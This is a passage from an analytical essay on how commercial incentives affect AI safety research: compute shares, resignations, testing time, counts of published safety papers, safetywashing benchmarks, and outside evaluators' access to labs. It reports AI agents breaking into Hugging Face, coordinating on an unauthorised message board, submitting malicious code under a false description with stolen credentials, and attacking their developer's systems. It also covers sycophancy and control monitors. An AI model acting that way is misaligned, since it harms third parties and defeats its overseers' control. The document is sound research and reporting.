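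The answer also depends on how much computing power capability research already gets. Taking one percentage point from a large research programme delays it less, because that point is a smaller share of the programme's total. Gan finds that once capability research takes more than 64 per cent of computing power, the chips should come from that research, regardless of how many customers could use. He applies this to Anthropic, where the share is 73 per cent, and concludes that it should slow capability work to provide extra computing power for safety.

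The accounts don't provide enough support for this conclusion. If free users count as customers, the figure falls to 66 per cent. Subtracting the 6 per cent of research computing that goes to safety lowers it to about 62 per cent, which is below the dividing line. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64 per cent, because the filing doesn't separate research from internal and free use.

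The size of the benefit depends on how well safety research works. Gan assumes it works well enough that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, another judgement he adapts from the AI Futures Project. If the original chance is 25 per cent, the early-spending rule lowers it to 14 per cent. He also assumes that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent.

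Gan models one regulated company and leaves out how rivals would respond. He finds that the delay and lost service a given rule causes depend heavily on whether safety work also advances capability. Anthropic's 6 per cent figure excludes work that does both, so a regulator would need much better accounts before applying the model to a real company.

### Closed teams and resignations

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it moved the remaining members to other research groups, so their work did not necessarily end. In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it closed a small team called Mission Alignment. Despite its name, that team mainly helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, so its closure is little evidence of a change in technical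 safety research.

The people who resigned gave different reasons:

- **Daniel Kokotajlo**, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.
- **Ilya Sutskever**, OpenAI's chief scientist and the other leader of Superalignment, left in May 2024 for a project that mattered to him personally. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.
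- **Jan Leike** left the same week. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that safety had come second to products.
- **Miles Brundage**, who led AGI Readiness, left in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish.
- **Steven Adler**, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI late in 2024, wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him.
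- **Mrinank Sharma**, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, and that he wanted to do different work, including writing poetry.
- **Zoë Hitzig**, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same month over its decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT.

Only Leike directly described a safety team that lacked the means to do its research. Hitzig objected to a commercial decision, but not because it had taken anything from a safety project. Kokotajlo and Adler worried about what companies might do with powerful AI, and they could have had that worry even if every safety team had enough chips.

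A resignation is useful evidence because the person has seen budgets and heard arguments that outsiders haven't. The evidence is stronger when the person expects to lose money by speaking out. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The company later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

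Resignations don't show how common a complaint is, because satisfied employees rarely explain publicly why they stay. They are also a poor measure of lost research. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of work, so the field kept most of what OpenAI lost. It would have lost more if he had stopped doing research or spent a year rebuilding his team. To estimate the effect on the pace of research, someone would need to track projects as well as people and find out which projects continued, how late they finished and which ones nobody resumed.

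### Time to test

Launch deadlines can cut testing short more easily than other safety work. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025), Cristina Criddle reported that staff and outside groups had just days to test OpenAI's latest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester told her that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

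Both explanations could be true. A program that asks a model ten thousand questions overnight can save testers weeks of typing, but a specialist may still need a month to notice that two individually harmless answers are dangerous together. The tester's account suggests that a short test would have missed some of what the long one found in GPT-4, but it doesn't show what the shorter tests missed in later models. A company could measure this by letting some testers continue for several months after a launch and counting the serious problems they find that the first week of testing missed.

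Companies have also accepted delays. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. When a critic, Nathan Calvin, questioned the company's commitment to safety, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed several decisions in its defense, including the delay of its Mythos model. Mowshowitz, who describes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. He also notes in his reading of the filing that Anthropic will slow frontier AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

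A serious accident can force an unplanned delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training and moved engineers to security work. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks.

These measures gave safety work more time and more people, at least for a while. But an engineer who moves to security may spend the summer closing holes in test environments, which makes another break-in less likely but doesn't teach anyone how to control a more capable agent. If the engineer came from a long-term safety project, the move also slows that project down. The effect on safety research therefore depends on where the engineers came from, so counting transfers isn't enough to measure it.

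### Research that commerce makes possible

Commercial growth can also speed up safety research by paying for it. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If safety research's share had stayed the same, its computing budget would have risen fivefold too. Anthropic has published that share for only one week, so we don't know whether the share changed. Even with a constant share, capability research would have grown just as fast, leaving safety research no further ahead of the systems it is meant to protect people from.

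AI companies' products can do some of the safety research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes delegating a growing part of AI development to its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports on a demonstration from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a starting score and a target score, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

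The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. That is cheap compared with a researcher's salary, and a small university group might be able to afford it. The result shows that a company can buy a lot of extra research time on this kind of problem. It doesn't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, because two people working 40 hours each would have had only a tenth of the agents' working time.

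Without a commercial market, models this capable would probably have arrived later, and so would their help with safety research. But the dangers they might help to solve would have arrived later too. The same agents can also work on making AI more capable. In Anthropic's sample week, 88 per cent of the computing power for research done by AI went to work the company did not classify as safety.

Automation helps safety catch up only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether it does. They propose that companies track measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital, including chips, rather than staff. A rise in that share would show that machines were taking over more of the work. To find out which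 kind of research was speeding up more, a company would also have to record how much faster its safety and capability projects were each finishing.

Automation may help most with safety problems like the one in the demonstration, where the agents could check their progress against a score. No such score exists for whether a future system would obey people once it no longer had to. An agent could spend 800 hours on that question and produce a convincing answer that its human supervisors could not reliably check.

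## Which safety questions companies study and which they leave

Frontier companies' safety papers are most often about training models on people's judgements, which also makes chatbots more useful. These companies have published much less on how several AI systems might fail together, or on kinds of AI that would be safe by design. Commercial interest can explain part of this pattern, but some of the same gaps appear across the field, including in universities.

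### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites and searched a public preprint server for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They sorted the 80 papers they found by the topic each fitted best. Then they considered how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products, and forecast which topics companies would take up.

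| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements | 31 (39%) | No steep decline |
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 19 (24%) | No steep decline |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 (13%) | No steep decline |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 (11%) | No steep decline |
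| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain money or influence | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Honesty | Make models report what they have learned is true | 3 (4%) | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Look for safer alternatives to today's methods | 2 (3%) | Neglect |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Some growth |
| Model organisms | Build simple models that misbehave, to study them | 1 (1%) | Neglect |
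| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm when AI systems interact | 0 | Neglect |
| Control | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 | Some growth, if outsiders show promise |

The small percentages at the bottom are unreliable. A single paper accounts for the difference between 1 and 3 per cent. The figure for multi-agent safety is zero partly because the search missed "Melting Pot 2.0", Google DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, whose title contained none of the search terms. The count also leaves out research that companies did not publish. Delaney and colleagues think this matters most for robustness, because a paper on how to block an attack may help the attackers.

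Usefulness to products explains the human-feedback papers well, but it explains the interpretability papers less easily. Customers rarely see interpretability work, and it benefits products only indirectly. A company might fund it to attract researchers, to prepare for laws that require AI decisions to be explainable, or to learn how to build better models. But all three companies had those reasons, so they don't explain why Anthropic wrote most of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may be the reason.

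Commercial interests could explain why companies publish few papers on safety by design, since this research may take decades and might produce less capable systems. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with nothing to sell, has also moved away from part of this research. It was long a leading supporter of agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and intelligence mathematically, but became pessimistic about getting significant results in time. The difficulty of making progress could therefore explain much of the companies' neglect too.

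Commercial interests can affect how researchers approach a topic, even one that is well studied. A company has commercial reasons to develop safety evaluations, but it also has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass. Nine papers on evaluations would therefore be evidence that the company was working on the right question, but not that it wanted a rigorous answer.

### What companies publish about AI in use

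*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies, Delaney's three plus Meta and Microsoft, with six American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper.

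On this measure, safety made up 16 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. This seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that commerce crowds out safety research, because safety was defined broadly. The definition included alignment work that makes a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", and companies have a commercial reason to make their products functional and helpful.

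One of the paper's tables appears to contain an error. It lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as the totals for all generative AI research, but these add up to 8,261, not 9,439. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so the totals probably leave those papers out. With them added back, companies still have a higher safety share than universities, about 15 per cent compared with 12 per cent, before the adjustment for authorship.

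Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4 per cent of all generative AI papers from companies and 6 per cent of those from universities. Many of these papers are not about safety. Only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the financial ones counted as safety research.

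The overall gap of two percentage points hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
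| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published about twice as often as universities on false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers. They published about a third as often as universities on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer who produces it. Both differences fit the commercial explanation. The difference in medical research is weaker evidence for it, because many universities have hospitals and doctors to work with. Companies and universities published at almost the same rate on persuasion, flattery and addiction. If companies avoid these subjects because flattery keeps users coming back, universities must have some other reason for avoiding them, such as the cost of studying real users.

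Lack of access can't explain why the companies published so little about deployed systems, because they hold the records of how people use their products and universities mostly don't. A company may prefer not to publish a study that could be used against it in court. But researchers' beliefs about which risks matter most are a serious alternative explanation. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to ignore misleading advertisements even if her employer would pay her to study them. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that gives priority to catastrophic future risks.

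The count probably understates what companies do. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and test results, some of which cover persuasion. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and 92 papers lacked abstracts. They also seem to have missed the final version of OpenAI's best-known paper on human feedback, which had 13,000 citations. Adding it would hardly change the number of papers but would greatly increase the companies' measured influence. Even without it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities, so their choice of topics probably affects what other researchers study.

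### How the whole field has changed

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examine how AI research, not only at companies, treats harm to Black people. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten academic conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 2,182 were mainly about safety. Over that period, interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 per cent of safety papers, agent foundations fell from 18 to 1 per cent, and research on attacking, testing and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent.

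Those early shares come from only 34 safety papers in 2020, compared with 1,282 in 2025. Over that period, the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to about 417, and the number of agent foundations papers rose from six to about eight. The share for agent foundations could fall sharply without anyone leaving the topic, because thousands of researchers joined the field and nearly all of them chose other topics.

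Researchers may have chosen this topic because chatbots had become available. A student can easily try to trick a chatbot and count how often she succeeds, whereas she might spend years on the mathematics of agency without proving anything. That would explain her choice, but companies also supplied the chatbots and have a commercial interest in learning how people might misuse them. Silva and Oduro don't separate company papers from university papers, so it is unclear from the trend whether ease of study or commercial interest mattered more.

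Some dangers that frontier companies name in their safety policies barely appear in these conference papers. Silva and Oduro find only 28 papers (1.3 per cent) on control, deception, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risks combined. Many academics take part in these conferences, so companies' fear of bad publicity can't fully explain the gap. Some of this work is too sensitive to publish, or needs models and laboratories that most universities lack.

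Harm to particular groups of people is another gap. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. This is partly because Silva and Oduro's definition counts most work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. But Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. According to Silva and Oduro, most companies' safety policies set no level of racial discrimination that would trigger safeguards, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do. Discrimination can lose a company customers and expose it to lawsuits, so commercial interest alone would not predict this much neglect. The belief that safety means preventing catastrophes probably contributes too.

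### Whether the forecast held up

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect model organisms for several reasons. A company that deliberately trains a deceptive model might alarm the public, and its results might lead governments to regulate or count against it in a lawsuit. The models are also simple, so studying them does little to improve the company's products.

Delaney and colleagues made an exception in their forecast for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered this work, because they thought the company might continue it despite the usual incentives. A steady stream of papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would therefore refute the forecast, but further papers from Anthropic alone would not.

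Neither of the later counts shows whether the forecast was right. Strauss and colleagues cover eight more months, but they classify research on deception as alignment, so papers on model organisms would be mixed in with hundreds of others. Silva and Oduro list model organisms separately and find three papers in six years, but they exclude preprints and company reports, where a company can publish without submitting anything to a conference. A proper test of the forecast would repeat the search by Delaney and colleagues on papers published since August 2024.

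If that search found many papers on model organisms, it would not necessarily show that convictions had outweighed commercial interests, because the interests may have changed. Delaney and colleagues assumed that companies would want to avoid regulation. But a company that wants its rivals to accept a common rule may benefit from a public demonstration that AI systems can deceive people.

The evidence on multi-agent safety is a little better. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent" from the companies' output up to March 2025, as the forecast implied. Silva and Oduro counted 19 papers on multi-agent safety among the 2,182. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect the subject partly because nobody would know whom to blame when systems from different developers caused harm together. That reason did not apply when OpenAI's agents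 attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they all came from one developer. A company has a strong reason to study how agents work together if they cause trouble as a group, at least when all of them are its own.

Delaney and colleagues' forecast for control research depended on outsiders. They knew of only one paper that explicitly took this approach, which proposed having a weaker, trusted model check code written by a stronger, untrusted one. They expected companies to adopt the approach if it looked promising, although they thought companies might be embarrassed to admit that a product might have intentions its maker didn't want. Silva and Oduro find only two papers on control, but their count would again miss company reports.

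### A safety method that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the hardest case for anyone who wants to separate safety research from commerce. The method has four steps:

1. A model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A person chooses the better answer.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, which predicts how much people will like an answer.
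4. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the second.

Suppose someone asks how to remove red wine from a carpet. A model that has only learned to continue text might respond with more questions about carpets, because lists of questions are common on the internet. After training on human feedback, it explains what to do. The same training can teach it not to insult the person asking.

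Researchers originally developed the method for safety, as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. It then became one of the main reasons chatbots were useful enough to sell. Commercial interest probably didn't create this line of research, because the 2017 paper that introduced the method came five years before ChatGPT. But it probably explains much of the research's later growth. Without products to improve, companies would have had less reason to devote nearly two fifths of their safety papers to the method.

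Commercial interest also affects which human-feedback questions companies study. The method works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they may not be able to do once AI systems are more capable than they are. One proposed solution is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Debate matters more for the control problem than making a chatbot more polite, but Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that bring benefits sooner. Their 31 papers include both kinds, so we can't tell from the 39 per cent how much work went into supervising more capable systems.

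Training on human feedback can also reward flattery. Strauss and colleagues cite research which found that people, and the models trained to predict their choices, sometimes prefer a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one. This can happen without a commercial motive, since unpaid volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as customers do. But a company that earns more when users enjoy its chatbot has less reason to correct the flattery.

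Whether the method has made the world safer overall is much harder to say. It reduced offensive and dangerous answers, and the money it brought in pays for other safety research. It also made AI products popular, which drew more companies and investors into the race to build more capable systems. To weigh these effects, we would need to know how much later the race would have started without the method, and there is no good way to find out.

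### When better AI looks like safer AI

If a safety test rewards general ability, a company can improve its score just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper checks how closely scores on common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, follow capability.

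They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They put all the tests on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination, which statisticians call the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Each model's value on it became its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability.

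For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models. For these five models, it is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. The correlation can range from −100 per cent, when the rankings are opposite, to 100 per cent, when they are identical.

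Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. These are some of the results for safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer behaviour:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
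| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

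More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company that relied on general progress to solve both problems would therefore improve the first and worsen the second. Ren and colleagues warn against guessing which benchmarks correlate with capability, because small differences in design can change the result. One common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had a 20 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another had a 96 per cent correlation.

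Google DeepMind reported improved results on part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety, but that part tests whether a model can answer a question correctly when the text gives the answer. Scores on it had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, and the benchmark's creators had intended it as a comparison for the real bias test. The measure was misleading, but using it doesn't show that the company meant to mislead anyone, since the benchmark was popular and easy to run.

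A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. A medical chatbot that knows more about drugs will give fewer patients dangerous advice. The correlation matters more for deciding who should pay for the work. If ordinary capability research will raise a score anyway, a charity that funds work on it may change little. Comparing different models also doesn't show whether a particular technique works, because a team might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together.

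Later tests found weaker links between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous actions in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and reports a correlation of only about 10 per cent between safety and capability. It measured capability by people's votes on which chatbot gives better answers. Ren and colleagues had classified scores from the same voting site as a measure of alignment, which shows how hard alignment and capability are to separate.

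*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. Among the first 21 models it studied, the more capable ones tended to be less misaligned, with a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment. When 19 newer models were added, the correlation across all 40 was only −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that the true relationship may not have changed. Models with similar capability still differed in safety depending on which organisation had built them. A company's choices about training and safeguards could produce such differences, so its reasons for those choices matter even when its rivals' models are just as capable.

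## What companies publish and what outsiders may test

Counts of safety papers leave out companies' unpublished work. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but the company had not published most of their work. Outsiders can check unpublished work only if the company gives them access, usually on terms it sets.

### Why a finding stays inside a company

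Safety hoarding means keeping useful safety findings inside a company for commercial reasons. For example, a company that discovers how to stop its agents from faking test results may keep the method secret so that its product stays more reliable than its rivals'. Companies also keep quiet for security reasons. If researchers find a phrase that makes any chatbot explain how to build a weapon, publishing it would help criminals, so even a company with no competitors would hide it. Some harmless, finished work goes unpublished because the researcher has moved on to the next model and has no time to write it up.

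*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects accounts from current and former staff, suggests further commercial motives. A company might withhold a safety method until a new law requires one and its rivals have to catch up. It might also hide a method it considers too expensive to use, to avoid questions about why it doesn't use it. The essay expresses confidence that AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It suggests that most of this research probably stays internal for lack of time or because the results are minor.

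When a company doesn't publish its research, for whatever reason, other people may repeat the work. If two rivals each spend eight months developing the same method against faked test results, one team's eight months are wasted. University researchers have to guess what companies are doing, and may avoid an obvious question because they wrongly assume a company has already answered it. When a company announces a result but withholds the data, nobody else can check it for mistakes. Legislators deciding whether to regulate AI agents can't consider a failure that only the company knows about.

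Hoarding probably distorts public debate more than lack of time does. A busy team should be about equally slow to write up flattering and embarrassing results, whereas a company protecting its reputation would publish the flattering ones sooner. Comparing the delays could help to tell the two apart. A company that keeps a flaw secret for security reasons should be willing to warn its rivals privately, and to end the secrecy once companies have fixed the flaw. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the essay, the agreement doesn't appear to cover methods for making models safer. If a company told its rivals about a flaw but kept the repair to itself, that would be hard to defend on security grounds.

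Testimony about motives would be better evidence. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the self-driving car industry said they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something to share for the public good. For frontier AI companies, the evidence about motives consists mostly of journalists' reports and the recollections of a few employees.

### Disputes over what staff may publish or say

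In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

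A fixed six-month embargo makes more sense as a head start over competitors than as a way to keep dangerous information from criminals, since a paper that would help them doesn't become harmless after six months. Lack of time can't explain the delay either, because the papers were already finished. However, the embargo applied to strategic papers in general, so we can't tell from the report how much safety research it delayed. Google DeepMind has also published a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to AGI safety.

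Accounts from OpenAI differ. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher there, who said the company publishes most of its research on extinction-level risks, but that colleagues might feel more pressure than he does. Steven Adler, who left in 2024, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. These accounts could all be accurate, since the three people worked on different subjects. At Anthropic, two researchers described a policy that favours publishing safety work, and one said it applied even when publication hurt the company commercially. They also said teams weigh the benefit of a paper against the effort of writing it.

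A similar dispute arose over OpenAI's economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to jobs, and that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after warning colleagues that his team was drifting into advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but also had to build solutions because it was a leading developer. His reply is consistent with the policy researcher's account. The dispute is only indirect evidence about safety research, because job losses are neither accidents nor misuse.

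OpenAI also restricted what employees could say after they left. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he later said OpenAI had removed the clauses requiring silence and allowing it to cancel stock options.

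These agreements didn't stop current researchers from publishing papers. But they gave former employees a strong financial reason not to mention any suppressed results they knew about. The lack of public complaints from people who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

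The investigators originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the activity. A report written after two days would probably have repeated the mistake.

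OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt's (2026) blog summary of the report lists other questions the agreement ruled out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Those are the questions a customer or regulator would most want an outsider to answer.

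The investigators also couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too, so security is a plausible explanation. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had played a small part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the agent summarising it did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no case of their agents lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

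OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators gave the company a private version with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI cited its intellectual property and allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

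The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR needs good relationships with AI companies and that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. This admission is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access influenced a piece of safety research.

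Dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. In a separate exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in its public report but had no editorial control.

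### The promise of employee-level access

Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether a company's monitoring works or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo, which itself tests models for AI companies, proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with the same access as employees.

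On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House document with a weaker pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge doesn't specify employee-level access.

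Anthropic took in six METR researchers in October and gave them company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

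OpenAI's programme began with a dispute over why it had fired three safety researchers in October. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, any evaluation would be less informative, whatever the reason for the firings.

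On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside them. The terms differ widely, even within OpenAI:

| Arrangement (2026) | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people for six days | Transcripts, message-board records and interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
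| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Anthropic can remove only a few predefined kinds of information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected safety tests | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

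Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any request for more access. Transluce plans to publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. These provisions make it harder to present a narrow test as a full inspection, though they don't reveal what a company has withheld.

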